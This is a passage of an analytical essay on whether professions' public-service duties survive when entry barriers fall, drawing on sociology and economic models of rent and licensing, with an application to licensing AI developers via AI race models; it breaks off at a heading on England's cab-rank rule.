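# Do professional public-service duties survive when entry barriers fall? Evidence from licensed professions and its bearing on licences for AI developers

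## The bargain between professions and the public

A profession is an occupation that requires specialised knowledge which takes years to learn, and whose members largely control who may join and how members must behave, usually with the state's backing. Medicine, law and the clergy are the classic examples. Accountants, engineers, architects and teachers have since claimed the same standing. Outsiders find professional work hard to judge, sometimes even after it is finished, which gives professionals considerable freedom and some opportunity to abuse it.

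Most professions also claim duties towards people who do not pay them. For example, a doctor has a duty to treat an injured stranger who has no money, and an auditor has a duty to refuse to approve a company's false accounts. Many writers explain such duties as one side of an exchange, in which the public keeps unlicensed rivals out of the profession's work and the profession does things that an ordinary business would not do. The functionalist bargain is the claim that these duties are part of such an exchange and that society gains from it.

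If the bargain is what sustains professionals' public duties, those duties should weaken when new competitors erode the professions' protection from competition. This question applies to lawyers, doctors and accountants, and has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals would license the companies that train the most capable AI models and attach public duties to the licence.

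### Licences, rents and subsidies

The economist Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), distinguished three arrangements that people often confuse. Under registration, anyone may do the work but must join an official list, as when a city requires street traders to list an address. Under certification, an authority vouches for people who have shown a skill, but others may still do the work without the title. In Britain, for example, anyone may offer to keep a firm's books, but only members of certain bodies may call themselves chartered accountants. Under licensing, nobody may do the work without the authority's permission. A person who practises medicine in an American state without a licence, for example, breaks the law.

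Protected entry means any legal or practical barrier that keeps unlicensed rivals out of a line of work, and licensing is its strongest form. But a licence protects only the tasks that the law reserves for licence holders. For example, lawyers may have a monopoly on appearing in court but not on drafting wills.

By limiting entry, protection can produce rent, which is income above what would keep a supplier in the market. If a solicitor would stay in practice for £60,000 a year but earns £80,000 because few others may compete, the rent is £20,000. High fees alone do not prove rent, since part of a professional's income repays the years of training. Licence value is the present value of the future rent that a holder would lose if the authority withdrew the licence. With twenty years of practice left and a discount rate of 5 per cent, rent of £20,000 a year gives a licence value of about £250,000.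 If new entrants halved the annual rent, the licence value would also halve.

Rent can pay for public service. For example, a law office may give free representation to tenants facing eviction and cover the loss with its fees from house sales. This is internal cross-subsidy, the use of profits from protected work to pay for loss-making service within the same profession or firm. In outside cross-subsidy, an entrant uses profits or investors' money from elsewhere to undercut the incumbents, which it can do without being any better at the work. A supermarket chain would be doing this if it handled house sales below cost to win customers and made up the difference from groceries. It would also be cream-skimming, which means entering only the profitable work that had been paying for the unprofitable, because it would take on house sales but not eviction cases.

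### What the profession owes

A public-service duty is an obligation to people other than the paying client or the owner, so it does not include doing competent work for the client. Much of the debate about licensing concerns competence, but clients pay for competence and have their own reasons to demand it.

The most familiar duty is to serve people who cannot pay or whom nobody wants to serve, such as poor patients, hated defendants and people in remote villages. Cruess and Cruess (2014), in *Professionalism and Medicine's Social Contract*, recall that until the middle of the twentieth century doctors mostly worked alone, charged patients directly and often treated for free the many who could not pay. Doctors who did this gave up both time and fees.

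Professionals also have a duty to refuse work that harms third parties, as when an engineer will not sign off an unsafe bridge. Professions differ in how far they accept this duty. Atkinson (2013), in *Medicine and Law as Model Professions*, distinguishes caring professions such as medicine, whose special virtue is single-minded commitment to the person in their care, from public professions such as law, whose special virtue is commitment to the common good, sometimes against what the client wants. Free treatment helps a poor patient whatever other doctors do, but refusing to approve an unsafe bridge stops the builder only if other engineers refuse too. If entry is opened to people with no such duty, one of them may approve the bridge, so refusals can fail to protect the public even when every member of the old profession still refuses.

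Practitioners also have a duty to train successors and share knowledge, which means helping to create their own competitors. The last duty is candour towards public authorities, such as telling a court about a precedent that hurts one's case or telling a regulator about a defect. Cruess and Cruess note that governments expect objective advice from professions but often ignore it. Such candour may do a professional little immediate harm but later lose them a good client.

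### The functionalist account

Functionalists explain an institution by what it does for society. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) lists some of the functions they have found in the professions: correcting imbalances of knowledge, strengthening the moral character of society, and keeping social order. The older texts are more specific than that list suggests, and they contain less about money than one might expect.

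In lectures from around 1900, published after his death as *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*, the sociologist Émile Durkheim observed that the public hardly minds when somebody breaks a professional rule. A bookkeeper who keeps careless accounts gets into trouble with his own organisation, but his neighbours think no worse of him. Durkheim thought this was because outsiders do not do the work and so have little sense of how it should be done. Since society at large will not enforce such rules, he argued, a smaller group must, and the more stable and better organised that group is, the more rules it has and the more its members respect them. The army, education, the law and the order of advocates had such groups, with inspectors, councils or tribunals. Manufacturers and merchants had no such group and met by chance and as rivals, and Durkheim thought their professional ethics barely existed.

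In Durkheim's account, the cause is organisation. Several of his best cases, including soldiers and officials, do not live on fees from a protected market.

A. M. Carr-Saunders and P. A. Wilson gave the association the same central place in *The Professions* (1933). In their view, a profession exists once the practitioners of a specialised technique form an association, which then tests competence and upholds a code of conduct. They intended the survey as a companion to Beatrice and Sidney Webb's study of trade unionism, according to The Spectator's *The Growth of Professionalism* (1933).

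In *The Professions and Social Structure*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1939) asked why individual members keep to their profession's bargain with the public. He argued that professionals and businessmen both want success, which he divided into achievement in the work itself and recognition from other people, in the form of income, reputation, appointments and honours. "Doctors are not altruists," he wrote, rejecting the idea that professionals are selfless and businessmen selfish. The two occupations offer different routes to success. People expect a doctor to treat patients without first asking whether they are likely to pay, but they expect nothing similar from a shopkeeper. A doctor who behaved like a shopkeeper would gain on the single transaction but could lose standing over a career.

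This works as long as good work brings recognition. Parsons expected normal people to feel torn when money or status went to those who cut corners instead, and he attributed "commercialism" in medicine largely to that strain. He believed that the whole occupational pattern rested on "a rather precarious balance of social forces" and that any considerable change in the balance could have far-reaching effects. His worked example was the growth of cliques inside administrative hierarchies, so applying the point to competition is an inference, though a fairly natural one. An entrant who grows rich without ever treating a poor patient changes what success in medicine looks like to everybody else. But the damage in that case comes from a change in what earns recognition, and it could happen even if the established doctors' incomes held up.

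Goode (1957), in *Community Within a Community*, described how professions control their members. They control admission to training, and some isolate recruits for several years, give them new role models, and punish the wrong attitudes. After training, colleagues control members' prestige and advancement, as well as the licensing boards. Members face real temptations because clients bring them problems the clients cannot solve themselves. They accept their colleagues' control partly because it shields them from complaints the profession regards as misplaced. Goode expected the highest rewards to go to those who meet their obligations. He also held that professions win higher incomes by controlling admission and by setting standards above what the law requires. On this account, higher income is partly a result of the standards, but competition could threaten the standards by cutting incomes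 only if income also helped to cause them.

Everett Hughes, a Chicago sociologist of work, distinguished a profession's licence from its mandate. The licence is permission to do what others may not, such as cutting into a living body. The mandate is the accepted claim to tell everyone else what counts as good conduct in that field. A legislature that lets pharmacists give vaccinations takes away some of doctors' exclusive licence, but doctors may well go on setting the standards for vaccination.

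The language of exchange came later than most of this. According to Cruess and Cruess, Paul Starr was apparently the first to describe medicine's relation to society as a contract, in 1982. A year later Rudolf Klein wrote of a "bargain" in which British doctors kept their autonomy and privileges and supported the new National Health Service. The best-known version now is Richard and Daniel Susskind's "grand bargain". Citizens and the state, they write, entitle professions to provide certain services, often exclusively, and in return trust them to act as gatekeepers of their own bodies of expertise.

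Other accounts of the grand bargain differ on what the public receives. In a review of the Susskinds' book on the law site Jotwell, the professions share and advance their expertise in return for status and monopoly. NSPE (2016), from the American society of professional engineers, names obligations to society instead. 2Civility's *Future Law*, written for lawyers, justifies the legal monopoly by the protection that professions give the public. A gatekeeper who admits only paying customers may do the job well without performing any of the duties described above.

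Atkinson gives an economic reason for having professions. Clients cannot judge specialised work, so private contracts protect them poorly. Third parties suffer when a professional is incompetent or too zealous on a client's behalf. Government regulation fails too, so professional institutions may do better than either the market or the state. This is a good argument for having such institutions, but whether they need a closed market to function is a separate question.

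### Professions as monopolies

George Bernard Shaw called the professions "conspiracies against the laity", and economists and sociologists have since developed this charge into a theory. Friedman put it most plainly in his chapter on licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom*, where he observed that the people who ask legislatures to license an occupation are usually its members and seldom its customers. He thought that American doctors had used their influence over medical school admissions to limit their own numbers, and that licensing had reduced both the quantity and the quality of medical care.

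Friedman also challenged the functionalist bargain. Defenders of restricted numbers had argued that if there were too many doctors, incomes would fall and doctors would resort to unethical practices to make a proper living. He found it extraordinary that leaders of medicine would announce that they and their colleagues must be paid to be ethical, and he doubted that the price would have any limit. His reply is a good one, but it concerns honesty more than service. Dealing honestly with patients may cost a doctor nothing, but someone has to pay for a free clinic every week.

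In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson interpreted the growth of the professions in nineteenth-century Britain and America as an effort by practitioners to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. To do this, she argued, they needed uniform training and control over who could sell their services, and the ideal of public service helped them gain that control.

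Eliot Freidson's *Profession of Medicine* (1970) examines what happens after a profession has secured its monopoly. Freidson treated self-regulation as the test of a profession's autonomy and thought medicine did badly on it. Doctors who distrusted a colleague tended only to stop sending him patients, so he carried on practising among other colleagues and patients.

Thirty years later, in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), Freidson defended much of what he had attacked. He compared professionalism with the market, where customers decide what work gets done, and with bureaucracy, where managers decide. He now argued that work requiring discretion and a growing body of knowledge goes better when the occupation itself is in charge, and he accepted that this requires some kind of monopoly. His main fear was that professionals would lose the independence to put the purposes of their work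 above the wishes of an employer or a client, which he thought likelier than losing their economic privileges. On that view, a profession's public-service duty could fade even while it kept its licence and income.

### What should happen when entry opens

If the bargain works as functionalists describe, professionals should do less public service as their rents (the extra profits they earn from restricted competition) shrink. For example, a law office that loses its house-sale work to a supermarket could no longer afford to take eviction cases as a public service. Public service should decline soon after profits do, starting with the most costly duties.

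On the monopoly account, the public loses little when entry barriers fall, because protected professions were providing little public service in the first place. Prices drop, more people can afford the service, and some who used to depend on charity become paying customers. The Susskinds give this view some support when they describe professions under the grand bargain as unaffordable to most people. Their judgement rests on case studies rather than measurement, but it fits badly with the idea that protected professions were serving those who could not pay.

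A third possibility follows from Goode and Parsons. If duties rest on training and on the good opinion of colleagues, they should outlast the income that entry barriers protected, at least for a while. If careers last forty years and cohorts are of equal size, three quarters of practitioners would still have trained under the old rules ten years after the barriers fell. A rush of new entrants would lower that share faster.

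| | Before entry opens | First few years | Decades later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties depend on rent | Substantial service | Falls with profits | Low, unless someone else pays |
| Duties were always thin | Little service | Little change | Little change |
| Duties depend on training and habit | Substantial service | Little change | Declines as new cohorts take over |

A study that covers only the first few years after entry barriers fall and finds no change in public service cannot distinguish thin duties from habitual ones. It also needs a measure of how much service professionals provided at the start.

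Measuring whether duties survive raises two further problems. First, the need for a duty can change along with its supply. Free treatment by doctors would have fallen when public insurance began paying for poor patients, even if doctors' ethics had stayed the same, and that fall should not count as a loss. Second, measuring service per practitioner can give a different result from measuring it across the whole market. If the old profession keeps its habits of service but loses half its work to entrants who have none, its average member looks as dutiful as before, even though half of the work now carries no duty.

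### Whether protection produces the duty

The functionalist writers make a good case that the duties are useful, but it does not follow that protected entry produces them. Explaining an institution by its benefits requires a mechanism through which those benefits sustain it. The obvious mechanism here, that professionals perform the duties to keep their protection, is incomplete because the profession shares the protection while the burden of the duty falls on the individual. A dentist who turns away every poor patient keeps all of her protection so long as her colleagues treat enough of them to satisfy the legislature, and each of those colleagues can reason in the same way. Even a profession that had knowingly agreed to serve the public in return for protection would need a way to hold its members to the agreement, such as Durkheim's tribunals or Goode's watchful colleagues.

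Cruess and Cruess concede that the bargain is not a legal contract. They base it on reciprocal expectations, only some of which are written down, in licensing laws and codes of ethics. In Canada, they note, provincial medical associations do negotiate with governments. But when they wrote, the United States had no central forum for such negotiations, and well under a third of its practising doctors belonged to the American Medical Association.

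The British government took back part of doctors' authority to regulate themselves because it believed they had failed to do so properly. This shows that a profession can lose privileges for neglecting its duties to the public. But it complicates the claim that lost protection erodes duty, because the perceived failure came before the loss of privilege. The privilege was also self-regulation, not the exclusion of unlicensed rivals. A comparison that finds weak duties where protection is weak has to rule out the possibility that neglect of duty led to the loss of protection before it can blame competition.

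Market protection and professional duty do not always occur together. Most American states license barbers, but barbers are not expected to give the poor free haircuts. American journalists need no licence, yet many will go to some trouble to protect a source or correct an error. Atkinson, who is sympathetic to professions, holds that an occupation can be a profession without controlling its market. These cases do not settle what sustains professional duties in medicine or law, but they do show that rent alone is not enough to produce such duties and that some duties exist without it.

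In the old professions, protection from competition and public-service duties may go together because a strong association produces both. An association strong enough to win a licence from the legislature is probably strong enough to train and discipline its members. If so, opening the market would do little harm while the association stayed strong, but a great deal if new competitors stayed outside it and old members gradually left.

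There is also some reason to doubt that the duties were ever large. Atkinson quotes Larson's remark that the elements of the ideal profession seem to come from the practice and ideology of the established ones. Professions describe themselves as serving the public, so a theorist who starts from those descriptions will find plenty of public service. Counts of hours donated, clients refused or frauds reported are much better evidence than codes of ethics.

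### Four supports of a duty

Professionals need a reason to keep performing a burdensome duty. The arguments above suggest four possible reasons: money from economic rent, fear of losing the licence, internalised norms, and enforceable law. Competition affects them differently.

Rent gives a firm the money to perform a public duty, but the firm can keep that money as profit instead. Rent is also the support most exposed to entry, because an entrant with outside money can undercut existing firms and destroy their rent without being more efficient than they are. Economic models can show more exactly when a profitable firm would spend rent on the public.

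Fear of losing the licence acts on each practitioner individually, which avoids the dentist's problem. It works only if the licence is worth keeping, the authority can detect a breach, and there is a real chance that the authority will act. Competition lowers the value of the licence and so weakens the penalty. If the £250,000 licence falls to £50,000, its holder has less to lose. The threat does not affect rivals who need no licence. Freidson's doctors quietly stopped referring patients to a bad colleague, which suggests that the threat can be weak even where the licence is valuable.

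Internalised norms, which Goode's training years are meant to produce, are attractive because they need neither profit nor police. In surveys that Cruess and Cruess cite, autonomy and respect mattered more to doctors than higher pay, which is some evidence that professionals care about things other than money. But these norms need continuing support from colleagues, schools and employers. The encyclopedia article *Profession and Professional Ethics* calls it a serious mistake to look only at the committed individual and ignore the social systems around them. A young lawyer in a firm that rewards only billed hours will learn from the firm as well as from law school. Cruess and Cruess also expect doctors to change if they feel that society has let them down, and say they may become entrepreneurs.

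A legislature can write an enforceable law that binds everyone in the market, including new entrants. For example, a statute can require every hospital with an emergency room to stabilise anyone who arrives, regardless of whether the hospital earns economic rents or its staff feel a duty to help. Such a statute still needs inspectors and courts to enforce it, and someone to bear the cost, since a hospital that loses too much money on its emergency room can close it. Some duties are also easier to write into law than others. A legislator can define a false statement to a court fairly precisely, but it is harder to draft a rule that makes a lawyer defend a hated client energetically.

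Most duties depend on more than one of these. Lawyers are taught not to mislead judges, and one who does could lose their licence and may face a penalty for contempt. Free work for poor clients has much less support. In most American states lawyers do not lose their licences for doing none, so it depends mainly on spare income and habit. If competition does erode professional duties, free work should disappear early, and refusals and candour should last longer wherever a regulator or a court enforces them.

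## Economic models of rent, duty and entry

Two of the four supports, spare profit and fear of losing the licence, depend on rent. Which of the two a duty relies on affects when it fails and what would preserve it.

### Profits that pay for the duty

In *Taxation by Regulation*, Posner (1971) proposed that regulation was partly a form of taxation. A regulator can hold the price of one service above cost and have the firm spend the extra revenue on customers who pay less than cost for another. Posner was trying to explain why regulated firms so often ran loss-making services, sometimes indefinitely, on the profits of other services. The usual assumptions, that regulation either imitated competition or protected firms from it, did not explain this.

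Chakravorti and Spiegel, in a study of entry into local telephone markets, connect this scheme to entry barriers. Often only the regulator's protection keeps rivals out. On Posner's view, one reason for this protection is that the high-priced part of the market has to stay profitable to support the rest. The regulator may want equity or universal service, or may favour the subsidised customers because they are a stronger political base.

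A small law office might charge £1,000 for a property transfer that costs it £800, a margin of £200. A hundred transfers a year would earn it £20,000 in profit. If it also takes family cases for people who cannot pay the full cost, and loses £400 on each, that profit would pay for 50 cases.

Now the legislature lets anyone handle property transfers. An entrant that takes no family cases offers transfers at £850. The office matches the price to keep its customers, and its margin on each transfer falls to £50. A hundred transfers now produce a surplus of £5,000, which pays for 12 family cases and leaves £200. The other 38 families go without a lawyer, although neither service costs more to provide and the lawyers care about families as much as before.

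This is cream-skimming, and an entrant can profit from it even with higher costs than the office. While the office charges £1,000 for a transfer, a rival that spends £900 on each one, £100 more than the office does, can charge £950 and still make money. Keeping its price at £1,000 doesn't solve the office's problem either. If it loses half its transfers, it has £10,000 left and can pay for 25 family cases.

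Some cheap services, however, need no subsidy. Brooks, Galle and Maher (2018), in *Cross-Subsidies*, follow the economist Gerald Faulhaber in arguing that customers who pay less than others may still help to cover a firm's fixed costs. Suppose the office already pays a junior lawyer who has idle afternoons, and a family case adds £100 in expenses while the client pays £150. That client pays far less than an average share of the office's costs, but the extra £50 goes towards those costs, so nobody else pays more because of the case. The office has a reason to keep taking such cases after new competitors enter, for as long as it stays in business.

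Economists usually think governments should fund the loss-making service from general taxes instead. Charging house buyers extra to help families in court works like a sales tax on property transfers. It distorts what people buy, and it falls on few people, so each must pay a lot. Raising £20,000 would take £200 each from 100 house buyers, but £2 each from 10,000 taxpayers.

Brooks and colleagues think this case against cross-subsidies is too simple, and give four reasons why a cross-subsidy may do better than a tax. First, it may be better than an income tax at identifying people who can afford to pay. Second, people may pay the charge willingly because it comes with something they want. Third, it may avoid spending money on people who would have done the desired thing anyway. Fourth, people may change their behaviour less in response to a charge they do not notice. The first and fourth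 reasons have some force here, because house buyers are often fairly well off and few know what their lawyer's fee pays for. The second has little, because house buyers get nothing from the family cases.

More important for professions, a cross-subsidy can survive competition if the law imposes it on every seller. Brooks and colleagues' main example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, which requires insurers to accept every applicant and, with a couple of exceptions, to charge everyone in a plan the same rate. Healthy customers therefore help to pay for sick ones even though insurers compete. A levy of £200 on every property transfer, whoever handled it, would likewise pay for the 50 family cases after the market had opened. Funding the duty requires a charge that entrants cannot avoid, and a closed market is only one way to collect it.

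Posner's industries also differ from the professions in that a regulator can order a firm to run a loss-making service, whereas nobody orders the law office to take 50 family cases, so its partners could keep the £20,000. Weisman (2016), in *What Do Regulators Value?*, found some support for Posner in how regulators carried out the American Telecommunications Act of 1996. He tested whether they allowed higher prices when the firm shared more of its profit, which would imply that they valued shared profit above profit the firm kept. This evidence concerns regulators who set prices, and most professions have no such regulator.

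Such a regulator would not necessarily favour the poor either. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner argued that regulation often serves groups of customers, not only the regulated firms. But on the economic theory he preferred, it serves politically effective groups, and people who cannot afford a lawyer are seldom politically effective. So even if rent enables a law office to afford to serve them, that does not explain why its partners would choose to do so.

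### Duties kept for fear of losing the licence

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would keep a promise about quality that no court will enforce. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty and that a cheated customer immediately tells every other customer, so a seller who cheats loses all future business. They showed that this threat does not keep sellers honest if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because future business then brings no profit. The seller gains by delivering poor work once at the price of good work. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for any quality they cannot check beforehand, so nobody supplies it.

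A price above cost gives the seller something to lose. The seller stays honest if the present value of its future rents exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. Adam Smith made a similar point in 1776. He observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals, and he thought the same was true of physicians and attorneys, whom people trust with their health and fortunes.

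In Klein and Leffler's model, new firms attracted by high prices do not push prices down as they normally would, because buyers take a low price as a sign that the seller will cheat. Firms compete instead by spending money they cannot get back, for example on signs and advertising, until a new firm can expect no more than a normal return. This spending then works as collateral, because a firm that cheats loses the income that was repaying it.

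Klein and Leffler count human skills among the assets that are hard to recover, so professional training can serve the same purpose. A doctor whose career income only repays ten years of study makes no unusual profit over the whole career, but losing the licence in the eleventh year would still cost a great deal in income. A low return on training is therefore poor evidence that professionals have nothing to lose.

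Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large a price premium must be to deter sellers from cutting corners. In his simplest model, a seller's reputation this year is the quality of its work last year, so a seller who cuts corners saves money once and then loses the premium. The yearly premium must therefore be at least the interest rate times the difference in cost between good work and the worst work the seller could get away with. If drafting a will carefully costs £300, drafting it carelessly costs £100 and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the premium must be at least £20. If only one careless will in four comes to light, the premium must be at least £80, because Shapiro's formula then divides the interest rate by the chance of detection.

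The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), describes the same premium as repaying sellers for the cost of building a reputation. Reputation is an imperfect safeguard even with a premium. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation rewards good work only after a delay, and that sellers who set their quality permanently choose a lower level than well-informed customers would get.

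In all these models, customers punish sellers by withdrawing their business. That works when a lawyer drafts a will badly but not when every lawyer turns a family away, because the family has no business to withdraw and the lawyers' house-buying clients may never hear of the refusal. To enforce a public-service duty, an authority that can withdraw the licence has to take the customers' place. In a footnote, Klein and Leffler raise the possibility that government standards in general still need a stream of rent to make sellers obey them, and they mention entry restrictions, minimum prices and a forfeitable bond as ways to give sellers something to lose.

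Shapiro's calculation carries over easily. Let R be a firm's yearly rent before it pays for the duty, c the yearly cost of the duty, p the chance that a breach costs the firm its licence, and r the discount rate. A firm that performs the duty keeps R − c every year, and a payment of that size for ever has a present value of (R − c)/r. Neglecting the duty for a year saves c but puts this licence value at risk with probability p. The firm therefore performs the duty if

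c ≤ p(R − c)/r.

For example, a firm might earn a rent of 100 a year before paying 20 for a duty, with a discount rate of 0.10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing its licence if it neglects the duty. Neglect would save the firm 20 but carry an expected loss of 0.05 × 80/0.10, or 40, so the firm complies. If entry halves the rent to 50, the expected loss falls to 15 and the firm neglects the duty, although it could perform it and still earn 30 a year. Doubling the chance of losing the licence raises the expected loss to 30, so the firm complies again.

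| Yearly rent (R) | Chance of losing the licence (p) | Expected loss from a breach | Duty costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 40 | Holds |
| 60 | 0.05 | 20 | Just holds |
| 50 | 0.05 | 15 | Fails |
| 50 | 0.10 | 30 | Holds |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 | Fails |

If a breach has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and punished, any firm with a rent between 20 and 60 can afford the duty but gains by dropping it, so its accounts would be falsely reassuring. Stricter enforcement can make up for lost rent, but only to a point. The authority needs to catch and punish about 7 per cent of breaches at a rent of 50, 20 per cent at 30 and every breach at 22. Below 22, even the certainty of losing its licence would not stop a firm from gaining by dropping the duty.

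The condition assumes, for simplicity, that rent stays constant, that the firm cares only about its average financial outcome, and that a breach leads either to loss of the licence or to no penalty. If the firm with a rent of 50 also had to pay a fine of 100 whenever it lost its licence, its expected loss would rise from 15 to 20, just enough for it to perform the duty. The condition also leaves out conscience, although *A Normative Model of Professionalization* (Pouryousefi, 2013) treats internal norms as a core part of how professions govern themselves. A lawyer who would give up 5 a year to avoid feeling ashamed needs only 15 of expected loss to perform a duty costing 20.

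Entry may also change p, which the condition treats as fixed. An authority will hesitate to close a county's only hospital, but it can close one of five because patients can go to the others. If new competitors halve the rent but also double p by making the authority more willing to withdraw licences, the duty in the table survives. This assumes that the entrants need licences too, since the threat of losing one does not affect a provider that can operate without it.

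Expected income matters as much as current income. Klein and Leffler observe that if everybody knows when a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest in its last year, because it has no future sales to lose. Buyers will therefore not trust it that year, so it has no future sales to lose in the year before either, and so on back to the start. A premium can still work if buyers know only that firms close eventually. A legislature creates a milder version of this problem when it announces that it will open a market. A firm that earns 100 today but expects 50 from next year onwards already compares a saving of 20 from dropping the duty with an expected loss of 15, so it may drop the duty while its income is still high.

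Researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart by when service falls. If current profits pay for the duty, service should fall when profits fall, but if fear of losing the licence sustains it, service can fall as soon as firms expect entry. In that case, a study that uses the year before opening as its baseline could miss the change. Economists have looked for the forfeiture effect mainly in banking, where licence values are easier to estimate than in law or medicine.

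### When licensing helps customers

Licensing might improve the service for those who pay, even if it did nothing for people outside the transaction. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland considered a market where sellers differ in quality and buyers know only the average. The price reflects that average, so the best sellers, who have better opportunities elsewhere, leave. Average quality then falls, and so does the price. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, raises the price that buyers will pay, and draws some good sellers back.

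Leland found that such a standard is most likely to help where buyers are sensitive to differences in quality and place little value on poor service, where demand does not respond much to price, and where better quality is cheap to provide. Surgery fits this description better than hairdressing. He also concluded that a profession left to choose its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low. That result supports Friedman's suspicion of doctors who control medical school admissions, but it does not imply that there should be no standard.

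In Leland's model each seller's quality is given. Shapiro let sellers choose it, and found a different benefit of minimum standards. If the law raises the minimum quality, a cheat saves less by cutting corners, so customers can pay a smaller premium to keep the seller honest. In the example of the will, suppose a new standard raises the cost of the worst lawful work from £100 to £200. The premium on a careful will falls from £20 to £10. Customers who want careful work gain, but those who would have been content with a £100 will can no longer buy one. Shapiro showed that the best standard for both groups taken together excludes some work that certain customers would have chosen.

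His later paper, *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986), treated a licence as a requirement to train. Training makes good work easier to deliver, so a trained practitioner has less reason to do poor work. Licensing again tends to favour customers who value quality highly. It can raise the total benefit to customers and sellers when customers cannot see how well trained a practitioner is.

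These are respectable arguments for licensing, but they give little support to the functionalist bargain, because everybody in the models is a buyer or a seller and nobody receives free service. The customers who lose from a higher standard are those who wanted something cheaper, and many of them will be poor. Licensing itself may therefore create some of the need for free professional work.

### Entrants with outside money

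An outside cross-subsidy can reduce a profession's rent without anyone finding a cheaper way to do the work. In the law office example, each property transfer costs the office £800. A new entrant charging £850 might have better software that lets it do a transfer for £650, or it might be a supermarket chain whose transfers cost £900 and which covers the £50 loss from grocery profits. In either case, the office's margin falls to £50 per transfer and its family cases fall to 12.

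Society gets something in exchange only from the software firm, which would save £15,000 a year in resources if it handled all 100 transfers. A government could in principle tax that saving and use it to pay for 37 family cases. The supermarket uses £100 more in resources for each transfer it handles than was used before. House buyers enjoy lower prices, but these come at the expense of the office's former rent and the supermarket's shareholders. A fall in price is therefore weak evidence that entry has made a profession more efficient, and society may gain nothing in return for a lost duty.

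How long the entrant's subsidy lasts also matters. Suppose the entrant starts a price war that cuts a firm's rent from 100 to 50 for five years, after which the firm expects the rent to recover. With the figures used earlier, the expected loss from a breach is still about 30, because most of the licence's value lies in the years after the price war, so the firm keeps performing a duty that costs 20. The price war would have to last about 17 years before the firm stopped, provided that it could survive that long and was sure of the recovery. Voluntary service that depends on current profits would shrink at once. A temporary price war should therefore reduce free work for poor clients more than duties that a regulator enforces with the threat of losing the licence. Both are at greater risk if the entrant's investors seem willing to fund it indefinitely.

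Outside owners may also have more to lose. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with many products risks losing sales of all of them if customers respond to bad quality in one by avoiding the rest. A supermarket that mishandled house sales might lose grocery customers, which gives it a reason to be careful that a small law office lacks. This protects house buyers, but it would protect families in court only if shoppers knew and minded that the supermarket did not serve those families.

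### Safety in AI races

Models of competition between AI developers predict how much care a developer will take when care slows it down and being first is very valuable. They usually leave out licences. The best-known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

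A team receives 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n equal teams, each wins with probability 1/n, so a little extra safety is worth 1/n to a team. But it also reduces the team's chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing to an equally safe rival costs e × s. The two effects balance when

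s = μ/(ne),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and four teams choose one quarter. More rivals and more enmity both increase the danger. Skill matters in the opposite direction, because if capability varies widely, cutting corners does less to decide who wins. With μ at 5 and e at 1, up to five teams can race at full safety, and a sixth brings the level down to 5/6.

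If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1. The lead works much as rent does in the law office, because it determines how much safety the leader can maintain without losing its position. A new rival that narrows the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces safety by the same proportion. But new rivals weaker than the existing runner-up don't change the leader's safety level, however many arrive.

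Competition can improve safety in the version where each team knows only its own capability. With more teams, the winner is likely to be more capable, and a more capable team can take more care and still win. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.05, the winner's average safety rises from about 0.63 with two teams to 0.69 with five. With enmity at 1, it falls from 0.33 to 0.17. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends heavily on whether they regard a rival's success as tolerable.

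In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager built a model closer to a business decision. Developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat rivals. The price of computing power affects how much of each they can buy. In the model, when developers are alike, more expensive computing improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. If safety grows faster, cheaper computing is the better policy, even though it also helps every developer compete on performance.

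Jensen and his colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer could make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. This is the closest the AI models come to the functionalist bargain, since a protected market is one way to subsidise a developer. Subsidising a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helped, but subsidising one only somewhat more concerned often made matters worse. The researchers calculated these results numerically for chosen values, so the results show what can happen but give little idea of how often.

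Developers in both models are careful partly out of self-interest, because they suffer from their own disasters. A duty that protects only outsiders would be harder to sustain. But neither model includes customers who might leave after an accident or a regulator who might withdraw a licence. Adding them would give a developer the same reasons for care as Klein and Leffler's sellers, but only if it earned enough above its costs to have something to lose. An open-weight AI model of similar quality, which anyone can download and run, would reduce those earnings for careful and careless developers alike.

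## Case histories of lawyers, auditors and doctors

Since the 1970s, courts and governments in Britain and the United States have removed many of the rules that limited competition within law, auditing and medicine, but they have mostly kept the licences. In the United States, for example, only lawyers may still argue another person's case in court, but they may now advertise and undercut each other's prices. Such changes can reduce rent without admitting anyone who isn't bound by the profession's duties. England went further and let new kinds of advocates and owners into legal work, so its experience is a closer test of what happens when entry barriers fall.

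### The cab-rank rule in England

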